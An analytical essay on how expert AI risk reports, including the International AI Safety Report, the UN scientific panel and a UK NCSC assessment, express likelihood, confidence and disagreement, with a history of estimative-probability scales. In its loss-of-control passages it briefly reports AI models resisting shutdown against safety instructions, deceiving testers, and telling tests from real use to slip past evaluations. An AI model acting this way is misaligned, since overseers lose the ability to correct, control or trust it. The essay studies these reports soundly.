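# How Expert Assessments of AI Risk Report Uncertainty and Disagreement

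## What a consensus assessment has to convey

A consensus assessment is a report in which a group of experts jointly tells decision-makers what the evidence on a question shows. Governments rely on such reports about climate change, medicines and security threats, and since 2024 they have received them about artificial intelligence. AI is awkward to assess because much of what governments want to know concerns systems that do not exist yet, the evidence on existing systems is uneven, and the experts disagree on some of the largest questions. A panel therefore has to report both its findings and how well supported they are, in words that a minister's staff can use.

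### The Safety Report and the UN Panel

The International AI Safety Report (hereafter the Safety Report) covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), had a writing team of over 30 people and involved a wider group of more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. They used evidence that appeared before December 2025 and made no specific policy recommendations.

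The United Nations General Assembly appointed 40 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, which completed its Preliminary Report within about three months of its first meeting (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The report covers a wider range of subjects than the Safety Report, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, but the panel's mandate excludes military uses. The panel's first comprehensive report will follow in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

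Both groups aim to inform policy without recommending it, or in the UN Panel's words, to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The line is not always sharp, since the Panel also calls a UN-based platform for dialogue between AI developers, states and scientists "one promising option". Still, the rule makes careful wording more important, because writers who may not advise a government on how to respond to an uncertain risk can offer little beyond an accurate description of the uncertainty.

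The two groups also overlap. Apart from Bengio, at least two members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, served as senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the Panel cites that report as a source. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups would be.

### The evidence dilemma

Both groups say their readers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about the effects on society, so governments must often decide before that evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues warn that a government that acts early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

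The 2026 edition contains an example of the risk of acting early and one of the risk of waiting. Some rules single out models for extra risk management by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to make a model more capable by using more computing power when it is run, so a training threshold may no longer cover models that its drafters meant to include. The example of waiting concerns biological weapons. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make such weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. They could have waited for firmer evidence, but the clearest evidence that the worry was justified would have been an attack.

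Bengio and colleagues attribute the slow arrival of evidence to gaps in scientific understanding and unequal access to information. The main scientific gap is that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Developers know what went into the training data and how a model did on internal tests, but much of this never reaches governments. Competition between companies and slow legislation make it harder to respond even where good evidence exists.

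The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Safety Report for the idea but puts more emphasis on delay, saying that it might be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". That seems right, because a government can also adopt measures whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to do this through safety evaluations, disclosure rules, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Whether such measures can help depends on what kind of ignorance a government faces, so a panel needs to make several distinctions that ordinary language tends to blur.

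### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is how probable experts judge an outcome to be. Confidence is how strongly the evidence and the agreement among experts support a finding, whatever its likelihood. People mix the two in everyday speech. Someone who is "90% confident" of rain tomorrow, for example, is giving a likelihood.

Bengio and colleagues report, for example, a 2025 measurement of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. The agents succeeded around 80% of the time on well-specified software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes. These trials give good support for an 80% likelihood of success on another task of the same kind. But they didn't include 30-minute jobs inside a real company, with incomplete information, limited resources and other agents working on the same project. An expert with nothing better to go on might still say 80%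 for such a job, but should have much lower confidence in that figure, since a few dozen observations of real jobs could easily move it to 50%.

Confidence also matters when experts judge an outcome unlikely. If their confidence is high, a government can reasonably turn to other matters, but if it is low, the government has reason to fund more research or take a cheap precaution in the meantime. Some panels define terms such as "likely" or "high confidence" in advance, a practice known as calibrated language, and they usually keep separate scales for likelihood and confidence.

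### One uncertain expert, or several who disagree

A probability between 0 and 100% expresses one person's uncertainty. Members of a group can disagree even if each of them is quite sure.

In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers asked how likely it was that AI progress in the next few years would compress six years of advancement into two. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Each figure reflects uncertainty, since the median respondent neither rules out the acceleration nor expects it, while the gap between the figures reflects disagreement between the two groups.

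Averaging expert estimates hides how much the experts disagree. If ten experts all answer 14%, the mean is 14%. If five answer 20% and five answer 8%, the mean is still 14%, but the disagreement is worth investigating because one group may know a fact that the other lacks, or may be reasoning from a different picture of how AI research works.

Whether the gap between the two groups' figures matters to a government depends on the decision it faces. A precaution might cost 1 unit and save 20, but only if the acceleration happens. On a simple calculation, it is worth taking when the probability exceeds 1/20, or 5%, and both groups' figures are above that. If the precaution saves only 10 units, the threshold rises to 10%, and it is worth taking on the AI experts' figure but not on the superforecasters'. A panel that reported only the average would hide the fact that the decision depends on which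 group's figure the government uses. Governments seldom know the costs and savings in advance, but the arithmetic shows why a reader may need the spread of estimates as well as the central one.

### Missing data and deep uncertainty

Some questions stay open because nobody has collected the data, and the effect of AI on employment is partly one of them. Bengio and colleagues note that most studies use an occupation's "exposure" to AI as a stand-in, which reflects whether AI could technically perform or assist with its tasks. Figures on how many people in each occupation use AI are scarce, particularly outside the United States. The remedy is known but laborious, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI asks for updated national statistics and more access to developers' data.

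Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on how to model a problem or on the probabilities. The course of AI capabilities up to 2030 is an example. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They treat all four as plausible and find little expert consensus on which is the most likely. The scenarios reflect different accounts of what drives progress. If returns on ever larger training runs diminish and energy or data run short, progress may level off, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after climbing from 1930 to 1960. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself, progress may look more like that of DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020 as new methods arrived.

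More data helps answer such a question, but slowly. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged that improvement had not slowed and was potentially accelerating. That is evidence against a stall in the period the panel examined, but it does not establish which mechanism will dominate over the following four years. A firm answer may come only after those years have passed.

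Where data are missing, a government can pay for measurement and wait for the result, if the wait is short. Under deep uncertainty, it does better to look for measures that would be tolerable in all the scenarios. Many questions involve both. For example, the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on economy-wide productivity, and it gives two reasons. Current evidence captures cost savings in existing tasks better than it captures new goods and services, which is a shortage of data. Forecasters also make different assumptions about adoption and the creation of new tasks, which is closer to a dispute about the model.

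### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster says "70%" on 100 occasions, about 70 of the events should happen. If 90 happened, the forecaster was too cautious, and if 50 happened, the forecaster was too sure. Chance produces some scatter, so when the events are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see between 61 and 79 of them happen about 95% of the time. The same check applies to every other probability, so roughly one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen.

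A well-calibrated forecast is not necessarily useful. Suppose 70 of 100 events happen. One forecaster gave every event a 70% chance. Another gave 80 of them an 85% chance, and 68 of those happened. She gave the other 20 a 10% chance, and 2 of those happened. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps anyone tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which makes it difficult for AI risk. For example, AI experts gave the acceleration described above a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%. If it happens, the evidence will favour the experts by 20 to 8, or 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by 92 to 80, or only 1.15 to 1. One outcome can't settle which group was better calibrated. Their records on other questions give some guidance, as long as skill at those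 questions carries over to this one.

### The choices behind one contested sentence

Suppose a panel whose members disagree must write a sentence about that acceleration. The panel has at least four choices to make, and it can make each one separately. The wordings below are invented.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Word or number | "Such an acceleration is unlikely." | "The probability of such an acceleration is about 14%." |
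| Grade or no grade | "Such an acceleration is unlikely (low confidence)." | "Such an acceleration is unlikely." |
| One verdict or a range | "The panel's estimate is 14%." | "Estimates run from 8% to 20%." |
| Named or unnamed dissent | "Two members, A and B, consider it likely." | "Some experts consider it likely." |

When a panel states a probability as a number, it commits to something that others can later check, and a government can compare the number with a threshold such as the 5% above. The number may also suggest that the members know more than they do. A word such as "likely" avoids that impression, but readers differ in the probability they attach to it.

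The confidence grade conveys information that the probability leaves out. The evidence on AI research automation is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that on one benchmark, AI agents beat humans at two-hour research engineering tasks but had lower success rates than humans at eight-hour ones. "Low confidence" summarizes this evidence, but a reader who wants to know why confidence is low needs the evidence described.

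A range can also mislead. The figures in "from 8% to 20%" are the medians of two groups, superforecasters and AI experts, but the phrase looks like a margin of error around a shared estimate. Because the figures are medians, at least half of the superforecasters gave 8% or less and at least half of the AI experts gave 20% or more, so many individual answers may lie outside the range.

Both bodies leave their writers some latitude in handling dissent. The principles and procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) say that the writers of the Safety Report should acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees, and that they can note dissenting views if differences persist. The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus. They present their text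 as a "broad consensus" and add that no member need endorse every point. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, objects that this smooths over the disagreement that the members were supposed to record. The objection is stronger for differences inside the Panel than for those in the wider field, since the Panel does set out widely divergent economic forecasts. The disclaimer still does not show which sentences any of the 40 members would have written differently. Named dissents would show this, but they would give one or two members as much space as the 38 who disagree with them.

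## How AI assessment reports have worded uncertainty and disagreement

The main AI assessments have mostly expressed uncertainty and disagreement in ordinary English. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of the Safety Report, has a glossary of about 50 terms. It includes "heuristic" and "cloud labs" but not "likely", "likelihood" or "confidence", so readers have to guess what the report means by "likely". The report does list what makes a source high-quality enough to cite, such as a clear description of its methods and a good-faith discussion of objections.

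The later reports start in much the same way. Bengio and colleagues open the 2026 edition by explaining its scope, independence and review process, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI opens its Preliminary Report with a mandate and a disclaimer. Both groups use likelihood words in their executive summaries, but neither gives a key to those words there or in the opening. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", and a government has only that phrasing to judge whether "likely" means 60% or 95%.

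### "Could" and "may"

These reports often hedge with modal verbs. Bengio writes that a loss of control over AI "could emerge" as capabilities advance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". In the same summary, it writes that AI agents "may lead to significant economic and scientific benefits". The panel's 40 members probably didn't think these outcomes were equally likely, but they used the same verb for both.

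Reports also use "may" to express doubt about things that have already happened. According to the Panel, AI-assisted screening of scientific literature "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60%" in some research settings. This doubt concerns the quality of the measurement, which is a matter of confidence, whereas the doubt about catastrophe is largely a matter of likelihood. Hedging can also vary for a single finding within one report. The Panel writes in a heading that AI models "may understand" when somebody is testing them, but in the summary it treats this ability as established and growing.

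Some statements also combine several hedges. Bengio reports that many economists "expect that potential job losses could be offset, possibly completely", by new jobs and by demand in sectors that AI does not automate. Read literally, this means the economists expect only a possibility, so one who puts the chance of a full offset at 20% could agree with the sentence, as could one who puts it at 90%. Such wording may appeal to a group of 75 contributors partly because nobody has to give way.

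A forecast is more useful to a government when it includes a condition and a number. Bengio writes that if recent trends continue, developers will by the end of 2026 train some models with 40 to 100 times as much computing power as the most compute-intensive models of 2023. Readers can check the arithmetic, since he estimates recent growth at about fourfold a year, which gives a factor of 64 over three years. They can also track whether the trend continues. The forecast does not include the likelihood that it will, but it is clear that the forecast depends on it.

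### "Some experts"

Writers often report a division of opinion without saying who holds each view or how many do. On the pace of AI progress, Bengio writes that some experts think "a slowdown of progress is by far most likely" and that others think "extremely rapid progress is possible or likely". These groups can overlap, since an expert who gives a slowdown an 85% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance belongs in both. The first group does disagree with experts who call extremely rapid progress likely, but the sentence doesn't separate those experts from ones who only call it possible.

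Bengio roughly ranks views by popularity, using words such as "most", "many" and "some", but gives no counts. He writes that most experts agree that current systems can write short computer programs but cannot reliably avoid false statements. He also writes that many economists expect modest macroeconomic effects over the next decade, while some expect substantial effects within five to ten years. He calls scenarios in which labour demand falls dramatically "relatively fringe" among economists.

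Bengio comes closest to a head count in his discussion of loss of control when he cites the "several hundred AI researchers" who signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He points out that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. A signature also reveals little about how likely the signer thinks extinction is, since a person can call a risk a global priority at 1% as well as at 50%. The number of signatures is hard to interpret because nobody has recorded how many researchers saw the statement and declined to sign.

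A new edition can also drop the words that showed how common each view was. In the 2026 summary, Bengio and colleagues write that "economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" on work. Some expect new jobs to make up for the losses, and others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The two groups now look about equal in size, whereas the 2024 edition attributed the optimistic view to "many" economists and treated the most pessimistic one as fringe. Economists may have changed their minds in the 21 months between the editions, or the writers may have shortened the passage for the summary. The wording fits both explanations, so a labour ministry can't tell from it whether expert opinion has shifted.

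The most informative passages about disagreement explain its causes. Bengio writes that experts often differ on the large-scale risks because they have different expectations about which steps society will take to limit them, how well those steps will work, and how fast capabilities will advance. For example, one expert might give a large-scale AI-enabled attack a 2% chance, assuming strict safeguards, while another gives it 20%, assuming none. They may agree completely about how dangerous the technology is and disagree only about politics, which a government may know more about than either of them.

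He does the same for the pace of progress. The disagreement is over whether developers can make rapid progress, and fix problems such as factual errors, by adding resources and refining existing techniques, or whether they need research breakthroughs. Researchers can work on that question, and a government can ask them how the work is going.

### "No consensus"

Bengio concludes the interim edition by writing that there is "no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are". The risks include large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. He also finds no consensus on how to predict progress or on automation's net effect on average wages. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues found little consensus on which of the four OECD scenarios is most likely.

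A lack of consensus can mean that opinion is evenly split, that a few people disagree with a large majority, or that nearly everyone is equally unsure. The last case isn't disagreement, and a government deciding whom to ask next would need to know that. Terms for agreement can be ambiguous too. Bengio reports a "broad consensus" on some points and a view of "most experts" on others, but doesn't specify how much agreement either phrase requires.

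All three editions also describe disagreement among the contributors. In May 2024 the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Knott, in *2025 AI Safety Report*, a set of lecture slides from Victoria University of Wellington, quotes nearly the same sentence from the January 2025 edition. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote, more mildly, that contributors "differ on some points".

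The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope, without the 2025 material on bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. This leaves less to disagree about, so the wording is not necessarily a sign of convergence. None of the three sentences lists the questions in dispute, so readers cannot check whether any have been resolved. The interim edition does have a short annex of differing views, which contains comments from one member of the advisory panel.

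### Claims about current systems

Some of the firmest statements in these reports are about existing systems. The claims about biological weapons and cyberattacks changed in different ways between 2024 and 2026.

On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was "no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk". The few studies available had not clearly shown that AI helped malicious people obtain pathogens more easily than an internet search would. In 2026 they wrote that developers "could not exclude the possibility" that their models would help novices. The 2024 statement reports a lack of evidence of danger, while the 2026 statement reports that developers could not show safety. Both can be true of the same model if the studies are small, so the much more alarming wording in 2026 does not measure how much the risk changed. That has to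 be judged from the model abilities that Bengio and colleagues report, which include giving expert-level laboratory instructions.

The claims about cyber risk changed because of new evidence, which the later assessment describes. In 2024, Bengio saw no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that criminals and state-associated attackers were using AI in their operations.

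Claims about current systems are useful because tests can contradict them, but they go out of date quickly. Bengio listed GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as the most advanced systems, and the 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025. Anyone who quotes a sentence about "current systems" a year later without its date is probably misrepresenting what the writers claimed.

### Evidence gaps

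The reports are most specific when the writers describe what nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues write that the harms of AI-generated content, such as fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery, are well documented, but that "systematic data on their prevalence and severity remains limited". This wording is useful because it makes fairly clear what data a government could pay to collect.

They also describe the overall evidence base as "uneven". For some risks, including harms from AI-generated media, they report robust empirical evidence. For others, particularly risks from future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. This is in effect a two-grade system, cruder than those in some other fields, but an official can see from it that the passages on fraud and on loss of control should be read differently.

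The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a different gap, in the range of people studied. The evidence on AI's impacts is "concentrated in high-income, English-language contexts", and economic studies lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work. A minister in a country where most people work informally can learn from this that the published productivity gains may not carry over. This wording is more useful to that minister than a general remark about uncertainty, because it identifies where the findings are likely to fail.

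In 2024, Bengio put an asterisk next to references from AI companies, and preprints with at least half of their authors at such companies, so that readers can see when a claim depends on a developer's own research. He also promised that the next edition would in some cases be more explicit about how compelling particular studies are, given their methods, which is close to promising evidence grades. The two-part description of the evidence in 2026 partly fulfils that promise, but it applies to whole classes of risk and does not grade individual studies.

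### Loss of control from 2024 to 2026

The reports use all these devices when discussing loss of control, where there are few data and opinions differ widely. The definition has also changed. In 2024 Bengio described scenarios in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even if it becomes clear that they are causing harm. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The newer definition leaves out harm and adds the difficulty of regaining control.

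An expert could reasonably give a high probability under one definition and a low probability under the other. For example, an AI program that does little damage but copies itself across the internet and cannot be removed fits the 2026 definition well and the 2024 definition less clearly. Bengio made a related point in 2024, when he wrote that an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse.

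In 2024 Bengio reported a "broad consensus" that existing AI "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk". Bengio also wrote in the same edition that known systems pose "no significant" risk and that the risk "appears negligible". The first claim implies that these systems pose no risk of this kind, while the other two allow for a small one.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues kept the strongest version of the claim, that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", and they no longer mention in their summary who agrees with it. They add that systems are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. They also write that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

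That last finding weakens the claim two sentences earlier, because if models can behave differently in tests, a clean test result is poorer evidence that a capability is missing. The claim may have rested on other grounds, since AI agents still made basic errors that would hamper any attempt to escape human control. But a confidence grade would have shown whether the evidence had become stronger or weaker since 2024. Without a grade, the sentence sounds more certain than its 2024 counterpart, although the tests behind such claims had become harder to trust.

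The summary by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't include the reassurance about current systems. The Panel writes that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. It also reports laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. None of this contradicts the Safety Report, because current systems can pose little danger if they aren't capable enough to do serious harm, even without reliable methods of control. But an official who reads only the Panel's summary will probably be more worried than one who reads only the Safety Report's.

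In 2024 Bengio wrote that some experts considered future loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". He gave no numbers and no time horizon. The first and third groups may not differ much about probability. Two people who both put the risk at 1% could fall into different groups because only one of them thinks a 1% chance of a disaster deserves attention.

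Bengio also explained that the disagreement is hard to settle because researchers have no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control or for predicting when the relevant capabilities will arrive. He added that expert opinion can offer some guidance in the meantime but cannot replace research.

The 2026 edition has a separate section on loss of control, but its executive summary no longer mentions that experts disagree about the risk and doesn't state how likely it is. The closest it comes is the general remark that some risks "remain more uncertain but could be severe". The Panel's summary has only the sentence that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". An official who read the three summaries in order would learn in 2024 that experts disagreed about how plausible loss of control is, and might conclude by 2026 that the disagreement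 had been resolved.

The 2024 edition gives the most detail about who holds which view, but it isn't precise. Bengio names three early computer scientists who worried about loss of control, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. He attributes the recent rise in concern partly to "a subset of researchers" who now expect highly capable AI agents sooner than they used to, but a subset could be 5% of the field or 45%. On the other side, some researchers argue that there has been little progress towards the kind of AI that the others fear.

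Bengio reported the arguments more carefully than he reported how many experts held each view. Mathematical models of idealised goal-directed agents suggest that many of them, if they plan well enough, would resist human interference, gather resources and avoid deactivation, because these steps help with almost any goal. Most of this work assumes that the agent's goal is chosen at random, but in practice developers can influence which goals a model acquires. He wrote that one mathematical finding and some early experiments support the concern under more realistic conditions, "although weakly as of this writing". He also presented both sides of the debate over whether more capable systems are harder to control. Such systems can find more unintended ways to satisfy an objective, but some recent models had become easier to control because developers had better tools for training and oversight.

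By July 2026 the Panel was describing deception by AI models as "increasingly observed in practice" and relevant to loss-of-control scenarios. The language about the evidence is stronger than in the 2024 edition, but it concerns a narrower behaviour, since a model can mislead a tester without gathering resources or escaping control. The summary does not specify how much these observations should change an estimate of the whole scenario's probability. An expert who put it at 1% in 2024 could reasonably ask whether the Panel now thinks it is 2% or 20%.

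### How much disagreement the UN Panel records

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to document disagreements, but the three-page executive summary of its report does not report any disagreement among experts about a finding. Apart from the divergent economic forecasts, the body of the report includes two differing findings on jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

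The Panel treats the contrast between the American and Danish figures as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That could be right, but the American figure covers young workers in exposed occupations and the Panel gives no age group for the Danish one, so the two may partly measure different things. Bengio and colleagues reconcile similar evidence differently. They report no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in certain exposed occupations, such as writing. They explain the difference by group of workers, whereas the Panel explains it by country. A government would choose different measures depending on which explanation it believed, but neither summary includes both.

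The Panel also compares proprietary and open AI models in a table, with a row on how well developers can prevent misuse. For models whose trained parameters anyone can download, the entry is "almost none". In 2024 Bengio described the advantages and disadvantages of open models as a subject of ongoing discussion among scientists and did not go further. The Panel's entry may well be correct, and it is more useful than saying that scientists are discussing the question, but the table has no place to record disagreement with it.

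The Panel had little time, and a preliminary report may be the wrong place to expect a full list of disputes. But shortening a report can also remove hedges that the members agreed on. The web page introducing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes its central warning as the claim that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". In the executive summary, the members wrote that a gap between capabilities and effective risk management "may" have catastrophic results. The web page's wording goes further because it predicts that the gap will persist, and many people will first encounter the report through a page like this one.

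### An assessment with a fixed scale

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that assesses cyber threats, used calibrated language in its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Every judgement in the report is supposed to use a term from the probability yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets professional standards for intelligence analysts across the government. Each term corresponds to a fixed range of probabilities, which the report shows near the start.

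Most of the judgements sit near the top of the scale. "Almost certain" or "almost certainly" appears 19 times, partly because the headings repeat the key judgements, and "highly likely" appears 10 times. "Realistic possibility" occurs in two judgements, and "unlikely" and "remote chance" in one each. The rarer terms are attached to some of the most interesting claims:

- Fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks are "unlikely" by 2027.
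- There is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or do not change.
- There is a "remote chance" that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

Each of these has a date, and the second also has a condition, so readers can check them against events. That is hard to do with a claim that something "could" happen. The NCSC's January 2024 assessment used the same yardstick, so someone who compares the two can treat a change from "likely" to "highly likely" as a change of opinion. Readers can't make that comparison between editions of the Safety Report.

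The contrast is clearest on cyber security, which both cover. Bengio and colleagues write that it "remains uncertain" whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI. NCSC does not answer that question directly, but it judges that AI will almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective, and that by 2027 there will almost certainly be a divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. The agency can commit to an answer because its question is narrower and covers a shorter period. A hospital network operator could plan around that answer without knowing whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall.

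The yardstick covers only likelihood, and NCSC attaches no confidence grade to any judgement. The agency draws on classified intelligence as well as industry knowledge and published material, so readers outside the government can't inspect some of the evidence and have no confidence grade to use in its place. The assessment also doesn't mention any disagreement among the analysts. It gives the view of one institution, which is easier to produce than the joint view of more than 100 experts.

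A fixed scale also requires writers to be careful with their ordinary English. According to the key judgements, there will "almost certainly" be a digital divide that makes cyber security at scale increasingly important, but according to a later heading, AI is only "likely" to have that effect. "Almost certainly" may apply only to the divide, but a reader who takes the yardstick seriously will notice the difference. Other predictions use no term from the scale, such as the statement that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". On a strict reading, that is more certain than "almost certain", which the analysts probably didn't intend. These inconsistencies are easy to find only because the terms have defined meanings, and similar ones may be common in the other reports, where nobody could identify them.

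The Safety Report may not be able to put its finding on loss of control on the same scale. NCSC analysts can draw on past attacks and on tools that attackers already use, and they look about two years ahead. Experts on loss of control have no past cases and no agreed method. But the reports also cover fraud, cyberattacks and the labour market, where data exist and a fixed vocabulary would be much easier to apply.

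### The devices side by side

| Device | Bengio, interim edition, May 2024 | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 | NCSC, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key to likelihood words | None in the glossary | None in the front matter or summary | None in the front matter or summary | Yes, a yardstick with fixed ranges |
| Grades of confidence or evidence | No scale; occasional words such as "weakly" | Two broad classes of evidence | None in the summary | None |
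| Modal verbs | Loss of control "could emerge" | Automation "could significantly reduce employment" | "May lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Yardstick terms in most places |
| Division among experts | "Some experts", "many economists", "relatively fringe" | "Economists disagree" | None in the summary; divergent economic forecasts in the body | None |
| Absent consensus | On the likelihood of the largest risks, on progress and on wages | On which scenario to 2030 is most likely | None in the summary | None |
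| Claims about current systems | AI "lacks the capabilities" for loss of control, by broad consensus | The same claim, with no mention of who agrees | Models "are capable of active deception" | Attackers are "almost certainly already using AI" |
| Evidence gaps | No agreed method for the likelihood of loss of control | Gaps listed in each section | Few studies outside high-income, English-language settings | A general warning that "technical surprise is likely" |

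## Words for likelihood and how readers understand them

Scales like the NCSC's address a problem that American intelligence officers noticed in 1951. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalls helping to produce a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, that March. It described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the writers meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

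Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had approved the wording, what odds they had in mind. Each gave a different figure, ranging from about 20% to about 80%. This troubled him even more than the misunderstanding with the State Department, since his colleagues had worked on the text together. It was the 29th estimate from an office only a few months old, and he wondered whether they had really agreed on any of the earlier ones.

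### Kent's odds table

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the words to numbers. They started with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but soon decided that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five grades:

- "almost certain": 93%, give or take about 6 points
- "probable": 75%, give or take about 12
- "chances about even": 50%, give or take about 10
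- "probably not": 30%, give or take about 10
- "almost certainly not": 7%, give or take about 5

Kent and his colleagues reserved "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. They told writers not to add an adjective to it, because phrases such as "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility" imply odds without specifying them. Kent treated "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms of "possible", so he also ruled out "could well" and "might well".

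Kent also considered combined hedges. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, a literal reader of "we believe it likely" would multiply the two and get about 56%. Kent thought that almost no writer intended this, and that readers should take "likely" as the operative word. The interim Safety Report's stacked hedges about job losses are similarly hard to interpret, and its readers have no table that assigns probabilities to the words.

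Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, accused him of giving language a bogus precision. He gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and of a table at the back of every estimate. By his own account, their best argument was that many readers are poets too, so a writer may choose a word with great care and still fail to get the meaning across. Kent's own usage was not perfectly consistent. His table puts "probably not" at 30%, and he lists "unlikely" as a synonym, but he tells readers that "unlikely" means about one chance in four.

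Other specialists had already defined the same words differently. Photo-interpreters called a function "possible" when the evidence made it more likely than the alternatives. Kent would have called it "probable". David Wark surveyed how people understood these terms in a companion article, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

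### Three scales in use

Many organisations have since adopted such scales. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, note that the vocabularies vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses the likelihood scale in Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). American intelligence agencies follow ICD 203, a directive the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued as *Analytic Standards* (2015). British analysts use the probability yardstick, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives its current ranges.

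| Step | IPCC | US (ICD 203) | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |
| 6 | Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| 5 | Likely: 66–100% | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| 4 | About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
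| 3 | Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| 2 | Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
| 1 | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| A 5% risk | "Unlikely" and "very unlikely" both fit | On the border of "almost no chance" and "very unlikely" | At the top of "remote chance" |

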